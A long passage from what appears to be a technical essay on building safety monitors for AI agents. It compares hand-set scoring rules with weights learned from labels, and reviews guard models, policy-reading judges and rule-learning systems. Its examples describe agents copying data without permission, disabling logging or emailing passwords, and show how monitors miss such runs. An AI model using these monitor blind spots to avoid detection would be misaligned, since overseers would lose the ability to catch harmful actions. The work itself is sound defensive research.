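The forms themselves are less reliable. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's answers for six of the attributes with the most common answer from six people on 200 prompts. Agreement ranged from 76% for actionable steps to 100% for fictional framing. The model reported actionable steps in 43 prompts where the people did not, and never made the opposite mistake, so the rules will treat too many useful answers as harmful. It also failed to complete the form for eight prompts, because it refused or offered emotional support instead. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm, so the failure rate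 was 36% in that group, compared with 4% overall.

The choice of model also matters. When GLM-4.5-Air filled in the prompt attributes, 46 of the 465 preferences reversed, and 40 reversed when Mistral Large did. An auditor with the recorded forms can at least find the answer that caused each reversal.

Labels generated from the designers' rules always agree with those rules, even when a rule rests on a false belief. If most logging changes are routine maintenance, designers can't discover this from a dataset generated using a rule that logging changes are dangerous. They still need some real outcomes to check their factual claims.

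### Supplying the policy at run time

With a policy-reading judge, a team can change the commitments without retraining. The judge can also restore a warning that is missing from the labels. For example, if unrequested logging changes count as dangerous under the policy, the judge can flag one even if such changes look safe in the incident log. OpenAI recommends its open models for nuanced subjects, for developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier for each risk, and for cases where quality and explanations matter more than speed.

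Judges often misapply the policy. On OpenAI's multi-policy test, described earlier, the larger of its two open models scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. More recently, *SafePyramid* tested ten leading language models and five configurable guard models and found them "far from reliable", especially when one rule depended on another or the policy introduced new concepts. Judging one rule at a time helped. Li and colleagues, who tested judges by deleting rules, point out that a judge has to find the relevant clauses, possibly in a long document, before it can apply them.

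The instructions around the policy also affect how well a monitor performs. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors had an AUROC of 0.52 on prompt injection when told to judge the content of a conversation, and 0.99 when told to judge the agent's actions. The rewording tests described earlier should therefore cover the whole prompt, not only the policy.

A team that already runs a guard model can adapt it to a new policy without a judge in the live system. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, do this in three steps:

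1. A language model reads the team's policy and labels a set of past cases.
2. Two small probes learn from the guard model's activations to predict when its verdict contradicts those labels. One handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" ones.
3. In use, the system reverses a verdict if the probe gives it less than a 50% chance of being right.

The live system doesn't process the policy, so checks take little compute, but a new policy requires new labels. The researchers tested the method on three guard models and two datasets, with GPT-5-Nano as the judge.

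| Guard model and dataset | Agreement with the judge | Missed unsafe cases caught | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
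| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement improved in all six tests, although Beaver's large gain on PKU-SafeRLHF came with almost five times as many false alarms. The method can also teach a guard model a new rule. The researchers' policy treated it as a violation when an assistant agreed to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall on it was about 12 points lower than on the rules they had learned. The probes reduced the gap to less than 2 points.

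The repaired system also picks up the judge's errors. The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of cases in one dataset and 93% in the other. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the system against the human labels, the repair had raised agreement in four of the six tests and lowered it in two. In those two, the original guard model had agreed with people more often than the judge did, so moving it closer to the judge made it worse.

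The same probes can signal that a new kind of harm has appeared in the traffic. Retraining them on at most 1,500 new labels restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 simulated cases. The method needs access to the guard model's activations, so it suits teams that host the model themselves. A version that used only the guard model's score caught far fewer of the missed cases.

### Learning rules that people can read

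Training can also produce rules instead of weights. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start with rules that experts wrote for an agent and revise them whenever they conflict with labelled runs. The rules combine yes-or-no conditions, such as "deletes files" or "the file is temporary". Each round has four steps:

1. Apply the current rules to the labelled runs and collect the mistakes.
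2. Search for the smallest combination of conditions that holds in every missed unsafe run and in none of the false alarms.
3. Use those conditions to propose edits, such as an exception to a rule or a new rule.
4. Keep the edit that most improves the F1 score, and stop if none does.

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and is 1 for a perfect monitor. In one example, a rule that flags every network call raises false alarms on nine package installers, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The revised rule still misses a script that steals passwords, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for runs that read credentials and contact an outside server.

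Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots.

| F1 score | Expert rules | Revised rules | Revised rules, separate test on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Household robots | 0.493 | 0.933 | 0.842 |

The last column is the best guide to future performance. The paper says the main test used runs held out from learning, but the reported counts don't fit this. The robot counts include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. The code counts imply 38 unsafe runs in the test of the expert rules but 48 in the test of the revised rules. For the separate test, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was evaluated on the other 30%, which is only about 57 code runs and 30 robot runs.

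Ten practitioners also rated the revised rules and a language-model classifier's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The rules scored 4.97 against 3.45 for ease of understanding, 4.83 against 2.73 for ease of improvement, and 4.80 against 2.77 for trust. The practitioners didn't rate the experts' original rules, so the scores don't show that learned rules are as easy to understand as hand-written ones. They also saw the correct label for each run and didn't have to spot a bad rule for themselves.

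Learned rules inherit the faults of their labels. AutoSpec is meant to learn from users who approve or reject an agent's actions, and Ma and colleagues did not test what happens when those users are wrong. In the first section's 200 runs, all of which touched data without permission, raters marked 5 of the 100 with a logging change as dangerous, and 12 of the other 100. A rule that flags all 200 has an F1 score of 0.16. Adding the exception "unless the agent changed its logging settings" raises the score to 0.21, so the procedure would select the edited rule. The exception is a sign contradiction written in plain words, so a person who reads the rule would probably notice it. That is an advantage over a neural network, but someone has to read each revision before it takes effect.

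*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) gives experimental evidence of the same problem. It uses a language model to turn a set of preferences into written principles. The researchers deliberately made the preferences in one test dataset contrary to the language model's own. The method recovered principles that reproduced those preferences, as it did for ordinary ones.

*VEPA* (2026) activates a learned rule only after enough consistent cases support it. This guards against rules that fit only a few unusual runs, but it doesn't help when raters consistently excuse logging changes.

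GAVEL, a system by Rozenfeld and colleagues, reduces the problem by having people write the rules and using training only to detect the concepts in them. Its detector uses a language model's activations to recognise 23 concepts, such as making a threat or discussing tax. One rule flags a conversation as a tax scam when both of these appear. In a similar agent monitor, the detector for logging changes would learn from examples of logging changes, whether or not anyone thought those runs were dangerous. Lenient raters could then no longer reverse the signal's direction, although the detector could still miss some changes or report changes that never happened.

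Across nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about similar topics. A classifier trained directly on the same nine kinds averaged 0.97, with a false-alarm rate of 7% overall and 35% for phishing. GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples that trained GAVEL's detector and the test conversations, so the test was probably easier than real use. On conversations from two public datasets, GAVEL's false-alarm rates were 8.8% and 0.8%. At the higher rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 88,000 false alarms a day. Developers could see which concepts triggered each one and correct the detector or the rule.

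## How well hand-set weights predict: the evidence since Meehl

A hand-set rule is a readable scoring rule whose signals, directions, weights and threshold people choose. It doesn't learn its weights, so bad labels can't distort them. A team might expect such a rule to predict much less accurately than one with weights fitted to past cases. Psychologists have measured the loss in accuracy for decades, using predictions about psychiatric patients, students and companies close to bankruptcy.

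Some studies compare a formula with an expert, and others compare hand-set weights with fitted ones. These comparisons are easy to confuse. Most of the formulas that beat experts had fitted weights, so their success doesn't show that hand-set weights would have beaten the experts too.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgments about how people would fare with predictions a clerk could make by putting the same information into a formula. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found between 16 and 20 such comparisons, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In 1965, with many more studies available, Meehl could find only one clear win for clinicians, and Dawes notes that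 Lewis Goldberg soon disputed it.

The later reviews are much larger. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe 136 studies on a wide range of predictions and conclude that formulas almost always matched or beat human judgment. Grove and other colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted by Pollock, that no more than 5% of these studies favoured clinicians.

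Many of the comparisons were ties, and the formulas' average advantage is modest. A search of 56 years of research on mental-health practitioners produced 67 studies and 92 effect sizes. In the most rigorous subset, with 48 effect sizes, formulas were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, risk-assessment tools also predicted violent, sexual and any reoffending better than unstructured judgment did, even after the analysts accounted for weaknesses in the studies.

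In medicine, the results are closer to even. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed predictions of how patients' illnesses would develop. The median AUROC was 0.73 for statistical models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the clinicians and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated in the four studies that checked whether predicted risks matched actual rates.

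Doctors have sometimes predicted more accurately than scoring systems. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies of predictions from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which rises as a method gets better at separating patients who die from those who survive. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.08. For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formal rules were rarely better than doctors. Whichever method ruled out disease in more patients usually missed more cases, so doctors and rules probably differed mainly in where they set the threshold for ruling out disease.

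These results are compatible with the older ones, because Dawes's claim was about experts and formulas that use the same recorded information. A doctor at the bedside may notice things that no scoring system takes as input. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a whole transcript could beat a formula that uses only three yes-or-no signals about it.

Dawes attributes the formulas' success to experts being good at noticing and coding the right information but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. Coding those features still required the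 doctors' expertise.

Dawes reports that Robert Holt criticised this research in 1970. Holt objected to details of several studies and suggested that prediction may not be a very important part of clinical judgment, which aims to understand a person. Dawes replies that anyone who understands a person should have some ability to predict what that person will do. Holt's point is somewhat persuasive for therapy but less so for a safety monitor, because the monitor is meant to predict which runs are dangerous.

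A formula can also beat experts and still predict poorly. One dean objected to Dawes that a formula for choosing graduate students correlated only 0.4 with later success, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Squaring these correlations shows that the formula explains 16% of the variation in success and the committee 4%. Dawes thought 16% remarkable for predictions about the careers of uniformly bright people aged about 20. A safety team might well find 16% too low, even if experts do worse.

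### When an expert should overrule the formula

Meehl accepted that a formula can miss a decisive fact. In his example, an equation based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would overrule the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

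The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Experts who may overrule a formula whenever they like will also do so for weaker reasons. Dawes points out that people remember striking exceptions, such as the student with a mediocre test score who later earned a doctorate, and give them more weight than statistics on many cases. When a committee admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it must also reject someone with a higher score, who might have had an equal talent that nobody looked for.

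People can also abandon a good formula because its mistakes are easy to see. Goldberg developed a formula that distinguished neurosis from psychosis better than clinicians did, and neither he nor Dawes knew of any clinician who outperformed it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor still stopped using it because it made obvious errors.

For an agent monitor, a broken leg might be an email in which the agent sends a list of passwords to a stranger. A reviewer who sees this should escalate the run even if its score is low. An impression that the agent "seemed careful" is a much weaker reason to dismiss a run with a high score.

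### Equal weights against fitted weights

Dawes's main subject is what happens when nobody optimises the weights. The article compares several ways of setting them on data from five studies. For each signal, people decided in advance whether a higher value should raise or lower the prediction. The researchers standardised the signals and tried three kinds of weight:

- **Random weights.** They drew the size of each weight at random but kept the direction that people had chosen. They did this 10,000 times for each study and averaged the results.
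- **Equal weights.** Every signal counted the same, again in the chosen direction.
- **Fitted weights.** They used regression to estimate the weights from some cases and tested them on others.

The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column is for the weights that fit the whole sample best, which nobody could know in advance.

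| What was predicted | Cases | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | The same 90 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
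| Faculty's later ratings of students | 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | Not given | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in every row. They also predicted better than fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The two rows on grades use the same students and differ only in who judged them, so they count as one test of the weights. The lead in those rows is 0.03 among 90 students, which could easily be chance. The lead for faculty ratings is larger, at 0.10, but a correlation measured on about 100 people is uncertain by roughly 0.15 in either direction.

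In the largest study, by contrast, fitted weights clearly predicted better than equal weights. The signals were 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and fitted weights explained 21% of the variation in diagnoses, compared with 12% for equal weights. The best weights must have been far from equal, and 861 patients were enough to estimate them.

Sample size accounts for much of this pattern. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them, especially when there are few cases per signal. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a team needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per signal before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The diagnosis study had 78 cases per signal and the study of grades had 9. The faculty study had three signals and 111 students, but the researchers fitted the weights to half the students, or about 18 per signal.

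By this guide, a monitor with ten signals needs 150 to 200 runs. That is probably too few when danger is rare. If one run in 100 is dangerous, 200 runs will include about two dangerous ones, and a team can't learn much about ten signals from two examples. A cautious team would therefore count only dangerous runs, and at that rate would need 15,000 to 20,000 runs in total. Companies that use a language model to label their transcripts can easily reach such numbers, as Alfano and colleagues did with more than a million pieces. So a shortage of data is a good reason for some teams to use hand-set weights, but not for others.

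Dawes's other argument, which holds at any sample size, is that sometimes no label exists for the outcome that matters. A graduate school wants to admit people who will flourish professionally, but nobody has defined this precisely, and measuring it would mean waiting at least 20 years after the students graduated. The school can still be fairly confident that ability and past achievement help, so it can standardise test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters and add them up instead of relying on unaided intuition. No one can check how well this sum predicts flourishing. The case for it rests on extrapolating from outcomes that researchers could measure, which sums like this one predicted better than people did.

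One of Dawes's examples is a crude hand-set rule that predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex, while only 2 of the 30 happy ones did. In a second group of 27, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with ratings of happiness, although neither count was a significant predictor by itself. In a third group of 28 couples, the correlation was 0.81. Participants in that group rated their happiness after keeping the counts, and one decided to get a divorce on realising what the counts showed, so the rule may have influenced the ratings it seemed to predict.

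### Copying an expert's weights

A team can also get its weights by fitting a formula to an expert's past judgments, then use the formula in the expert's place. Henry Wallace suggested studying the judges of corn competitions this way in 1923. In all five of Dawes's studies, the formula predicted the outcome better than the people whose judgments it was fitted to, probably because it applied their policy consistently.

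Libby's 1976 study of bank loan officers looked like an exception until Goldberg reanalyzed it. The officers used five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for formulas fitted to their judgments. Some of the ratios had extreme values, and after Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat the officer whose judgments they were fitted to. The most accurate rule used only one ratio, assets to liabilities. It classified 80% of the companies correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

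The random weights predicted about as well as the formulas that copied the judges, so the judges' sense of how much each signal should count added little. Both sets of weights were applied consistently and counted each signal in the right direction. If the researchers had also drawn the directions at random, the average correlation would have been zero, because every set of weights would have been as likely as its exact opposite.

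### Why the size of a weight matters so little

The mathematics is simple when there are two signals, X and Y. Suppose they are uncorrelated and standardised, so that each has a variance of 1. One designer thinks Y matters twice as much as X and uses the score X + 2Y. Another thinks the opposite and uses 2X + Y. The covariance of their scores is

Cov(X + 2Y, 2X + Y) = 2 Var(X) + 2 Var(Y) = 4

Each score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is

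4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.80

The designers disagree by a factor of four about the relative importance of the signals, yet their scores mostly rise and fall together. If they compromise on X + Y, its correlation with either original score is 3 / √(2 × 5) = 0.95. The scores agree even more when the signals overlap. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the 0.80 becomes

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

which is 0.93 when r is 0.5. Signals of danger in an agent's run are often positively correlated, since an agent that is doing something harmful may set off several at once.

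Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, extends the argument to any number of signals. Suppose there are k uncorrelated standardised signals, and the outcome is standardised too. The best weight for each signal could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75 with equal probability, but the designer gives every signal 0.5. If e is the error in one weight, the expected loss of explained variance from that signal is the average of e²:

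(1 / 0.5) × ∫ e² de, from −0.25 to 0.25, = 1/48

The total expected loss is therefore k/48. Wainer's paper gives k/96 because its calculation leaves out the factor 1/0.5 that turns the integral into an average. The corrected loss is still small. With three signals, the best weights explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights explain about 6 percentage points less.

This comparison also favors fitting, because it assumes that a designer could know the best weights. In practice, they have to be estimated from a sample. The estimates pick up chance patterns, and a few unusual cases can change them a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from data. Wainer therefore recommends them even for large samples when the aim is only to predict. Dawes's data on 861 patients give good reason to doubt such a general recommendation, since the best weights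 there clearly weren't in a narrow range.

### Why a wrong sign matters more

Now suppose two designers give both signals the same importance but disagree about the direction of Y. The covariance of their scores is

Cov(X + Y, X − Y) = Var(X) − Var(Y) = 0

so the scores are uncorrelated, and knowing one is no help in predicting the other. Overlap between the signals doesn't change this, because the terms that involve their correlation cancel out.

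Wainer says the method works only if each signal's direction is right. Designers should leave out any signal whose direction they don't know, and check that the remaining signals correlate positively with each other once they all point towards the outcome. If a regression on the same data keeps giving one signal a large negative weight, Wainer advises looking for a suppressor, like the count of requested logging changes in the section on testing. Adding up the signals would lose the benefit of subtracting the suppressor.

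A weight with the wrong sign is harder to notice when there are more signals. The table starts with ten uncorrelated standardised signals, each with a weight of 1, then changes one of the weights.

| Change to one of the ten weights | Correlation with the original score |
|---|---|
| Double it | 0.96 |
| Set it to zero | 0.95 |
| Reverse it | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.80 would look respectable in most evaluations. The figure can be much higher if the signal is rare. Suppose a monitor's other signals add up to a score with a standard deviation of 1, and a severe finding that occurs in one run in 1,000 should add 3. A faulty monitor subtracts 3 instead. Because the finding is so rare, it contributes a variance of only 3² × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.009. If it is independent of the other signals, the correlation between the correct and faulty scores is

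(1 − 0.009) / (1 + 0.009) = 0.98

About ten in 10,000 runs contain the severe finding. The correct score usually puts them near the top of the review queue, and the faulty one usually puts them near the bottom. A team that looked only at the correlation would think the two monitors were interchangeable.

Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation ignores how serious mistakes are. Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, such as the best applicants for a fixed number of places, and that a correlation reflects the order of the options well. This defence is reasonable for admissions but much weaker for a safety monitor, because a handful of severe runs can account for most of the harm while hardly affecting the correlation. The evidence that weights don't matter much therefore applies only to ordinary cases.

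### Rounded checklists

A more recent test asks how coarse a formula's weights can be. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, wanted rules that judges and doctors could apply in their heads. Their method has three steps:

1. **Select.** Add signals one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit, until there are k of them.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression to those signals, with a penalty that shrinks the weights.
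3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest is M or −M, and round each one to the nearest whole number.

If β is a fitted weight and β_max is the largest in absolute size, the rounded weight is

w = round(M × β / |β_max|)

The monitor with three signals had weights of 1.5 for a logging change, 2 for unauthorised data access and 0.5 for a long run. With M = 3, the weights become 2, 3 and 1, and the rounded rule ranks all eight possible runs exactly as the original did. With M = 1, they become 1, 1 and 0, so run length has no effect and the other two signals count equally.

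Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets, on problems such as identifying malignant cells and predicting who would repay a loan. Rules with at most five signals and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUROC of 0.87. Ordinary logistic regression with every available signal, 20 on average, did about as well. A random forest, which can represent more complicated patterns, reached 0.92. Rounding the regression weights lowered performance by less than one percentage point.

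The researchers also studied more than 100,000 decisions on whether to release defendants before trial. They estimate that judges who followed a simple rule could detain a third fewer people while more defendants turned up for court. This estimate depends on assumptions, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared. The researchers estimated those outcomes statistically and tested how much unrecorded differences between defendants could change the results.

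These results support coarse weights, but not necessarily hand-set ones. The signals, their directions and their approximate weights came from data, and people only limited the weights' precision. Rounding keeps a wrong sign unless the weight rounds to zero. If the fitted weight on logging were −0.95 and the largest weight were 2, a logging change would still score −1 on the rounded checklist.

### Equal weights in agent monitoring

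Naagarajan and Streif compared equal and tuned weights directly in a monitor that detects failed agent runs. It combines three signals: how far the agent's internal activations are from those in successful runs, how far its text is from the text of successful runs, and whether a tool returned an error. The researchers chose the directions themselves, so that a higher value always means a more suspicious run. They standardised each signal using successful runs only and added the results:

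score = Σ (signal − average in successful runs) / (standard deviation in successful runs)

Equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.859 and weights tuned on labelled failures gave 0.862, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests. When the researchers kept each successful run out of the reference data used to score it, equal weights gave 0.813, which is a better estimate of performance in real use. They don't report a result for tuned weights under that stricter test.

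The result was close partly because the text signal alone had an AUROC of 0.857, so combining it with the others hardly helped, and no choice of positive weights could do much better or worse. The test was also small, with 165 runs, of which only 21 succeeded. With more successful runs, tuning might have produced a real improvement.

The same data include a model with far too many weights to estimate reliably. The researchers used the labels to train a probe on 4,096 activation values. It reached only 0.793, while a simple measure of distance from normal activations, which needed no failure labels, reached 0.842. The researchers attribute the probe's result to the shortage of successful runs. The result also fits Dawes's guide, which implies that a probe of that size needs at least 60,000 cases.

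A monitor with an AUROC above 0.8 can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, the equally weighted monitor caught 63% of the failures. Only about a quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and about one in 17 if 1% failed. The researchers recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first.

### What people can't put into words

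A hand-set rule can only use signals that someone has named. If experts recognise danger by features they can't describe, the rule will miss those features however well its designers choose the weights. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this matters in seven fields, including software, mathematics, law, academic research and fiction.

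They collected 2.8 million texts along with evidence of what people thought of them, such as votes, acceptances and prizes. They then trained two kinds of model to predict these judgments. One received only scores on named criteria, some computed by programs and others assigned by a language model that read a written description. The other could also read the text itself. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

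(AUROC with criteria only − 0.5) / (AUROC with the full text − 0.5)

For votes on short stories, the figures were 0.665 and 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each, to remove what guessing would achieve, leaves 0.165 and 0.292, so the criteria captured 57% of the predictable preference. By field, they captured at least 85% in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. They captured less on some tasks within a field, missing up to 28% in software.

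The missing part affected which texts the models chose. When the two models picked different papers as likely to be highly cited, the full model's choice was right 4.4 times as often. The texts that only the full model rated highly tended to be clear, new or surprising, according to people who compared them. A policy could list these qualities, but it is hard to define exactly what would count as each.

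Spangher and colleagues also found support for simple ways of combining signals. Replacing their model for combining the criteria with logistic regression, decision trees or a small neural network made no difference to accuracy on new cases. The number of criteria mattered more, but the gains from adding them soon shrank. For the short stories, 8 criteria gave an AUROC of 0.607 and 144 gave 0.665. Guessing would give 0.5, so the first 8 provided about two-thirds of the total improvement.

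This study doesn't test hand-set weights, since every version used training to combine the criteria. Its automated search also chose criteria that predicted the judgments, so criteria that a policy team came up with itself would probably predict them less well. None of the labels concerned safety. Harmful actions such as deleting files without permission may be much easier to describe than good fiction, while manipulation of a user may be harder.

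A monitor shouldn't always learn what the criteria miss. In mathematics, checking whether an answer was correct barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUROC of at most 0.55, while criteria about clear and complete argument reached about 0.65. A team that wanted correct answers would be wise to keep the correctness check, even though it predicted acceptance less well.

### Accuracy on the recorded label

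In nearly all the evidence on hand-set weights, researchers scored each rule by how well it predicted a recorded label, which may differ from the true outcome. In Dawes's table, the labels were diagnoses, first-year grades and professors' opinions of their students. The ellipses are the one clear exception, because the experimenters assigned each ellipse a value by a formula based on its size, shape and shade, so the label was the true outcome by definition. Equal weights matched the best weights, at 0.97, even though the formula multiplied the three features in pairs instead of adding them.

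The labels also covered only admitted students, since a graduate school can't compare its predictions with later success for applicants it rejected. Dawes notes that this selection narrows the range of scores and can create negative correlations between them, because a student admitted with poor grades was probably strong in other ways. Both effects make it harder to tell how well a rule would have worked for all applicants.

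Dawes agreed that the results could differ for a more important, long-term outcome, but said that critics had produced no such example in 25 years. That is a fair reply to someone who believes experts would do better. It doesn't help a team choose between hand-set and fitted weights when the label is misleading, because a test on that label favours whichever weights reproduce its errors.

The incident log from the earlier sections shows how large the effect can be. A rule that correctly treated logging changes as a warning did worse than guessing at predicting the logged incidents, and the fitted rule did better. But the first rule was better than the fitted one at predicting the harm that would have occurred without the reviewers. A researcher reviewing hand-set weights who used the log as the outcome would have counted this case as a win for fitting.

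## Building a hand-set rule and deciding whether to use it

A team that doesn't trust its labels can build a monitor directly from its stated commitments. The three-signal monitor, for example, has three commitments from the section on writing criteria: a logging change never lowers the score, unauthorised data access outranks the other two signals combined, and length doesn't affect the score. The team works through six steps.

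1. Choose the signals. For each harm in the commitments, list what it would leave behind in the agent's records, and keep the signals that a program can detect reliably. Length drops out here because the designers called it irrelevant.
2. Give each signal a direction before looking at any labels, and leave out any signal whose direction nobody can justify. Both remaining signals point towards danger.
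3. Put the signals on one scale. Leave yes-or-no signals at 0 and 1, and standardise counts, such as the number of files read, using ordinary runs. Don't standardise rare yes-or-no signals, because one that appears in one run in 1,000 would count as about 32 standard deviations when present.
4. Set the weights from the commitments, using the smallest whole numbers that satisfy them. A logging change gets 1, and unauthorised access gets 2 because it has to outrank the rest combined. Signals that no commitment ranks can share a weight, which usually costs little accuracy if the directions are right.
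5. Set the threshold from the review budget, by counting how many recent runs would reach each score.
6. Test the rule on pairs of runs and on an audit set, just like a trained monitor.

The result is

score = 2 × (data without permission) + 1 × (logging changed)

Suppose the company has 10,000 runs a day and its reviewers can read 150 of them.

| Score | Signals present | Runs per day | Runs flagged with the threshold here |
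|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Data without permission | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | Logging changed | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0 | Neither | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The rule has only four possible scores, so no threshold flags exactly the 150 runs that reviewers can check each day. A threshold of 2 flags 100, and a threshold of 1 would flag far too many. The reviewers can use the other 50 places for a random sample of runs below the threshold, to find out what the rule misses. If they find no harm in 1,500 such runs over a month, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.2% on the rate of harm in unflagged runs. At that limit, about 20 of the 9,900 unflagged runs each day would be harmful.

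The hand-set rule and the faulty monitor from the first section rank the following two runs differently. In run A, the agent copies customer records without permission and turns off its logging, all in a few steps. In run B, it copies the records, leaves logging alone and takes a long time. The monitor, which had learned a weight of −0.8 for logging changes, gives A a 5.7% probability of danger and B 18.2%, so at a threshold of 10% it flags only B. The hand-set rule gives A 3 points and B 2, so reviewers see both, with A first.

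*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a larger rule of this kind. It describes an agent's state by the most sensitive data the agent has read (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used (four levels) and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve if-then rules, applied in order, assign each of the 60 combinations a level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible is in violation.

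Anyone can check all 60 combinations by hand. More sensitive data, a more powerful tool or an irreversible action never lowers the level, so the rule has no sign contradictions. Three of the twelve rules are redundant because a later rule would assign the same level. The check also reveals a gap in the rule, which counts all 24 combinations in which the agent has read nothing beyond public data as safe. An agent that wiped a server without reading anything sensitive would get the lowest possible rating.

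### How hand-set rules fail

That gap is typical, because people can't think of every signal and tend to include those that are easy to record. British hospitals use a score called NEWS2 to spot patients who are getting worse. It adds up points for vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, that experts chose from clinical experience. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. According to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, manual scores like this one also do worse for some groups of patients.

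Some harms come from a sequence of steps that look harmless one at a time. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a keyword rule that flagged any use of a network tool and any code run with sensitive data. It flagged 17 of 38 violating runs and 19 of 34 safe ones, so it flagged safe runs at a higher rate than violating ones. Part of the problem was that the rule could react only when the agent called the dangerous tool, which was often too late.

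A weighted sum also can't make one signal count only when another is present. Sending an email is usually harmless, but alarming if the agent has just read a password file. If the rule gives emails a weight of 1, every email raises the score by 1, whatever the agent has read. Designers can add a signal for the combination, or use if-then rules as Dhodapkar and Pishori do. But 20 signals have 190 possible pairs, and designers are unlikely to think through all of them. Trained models can find such combinations in data. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* gives this and their ability to use trends as main reasons to prefer them to hand-weighted hospital scores.

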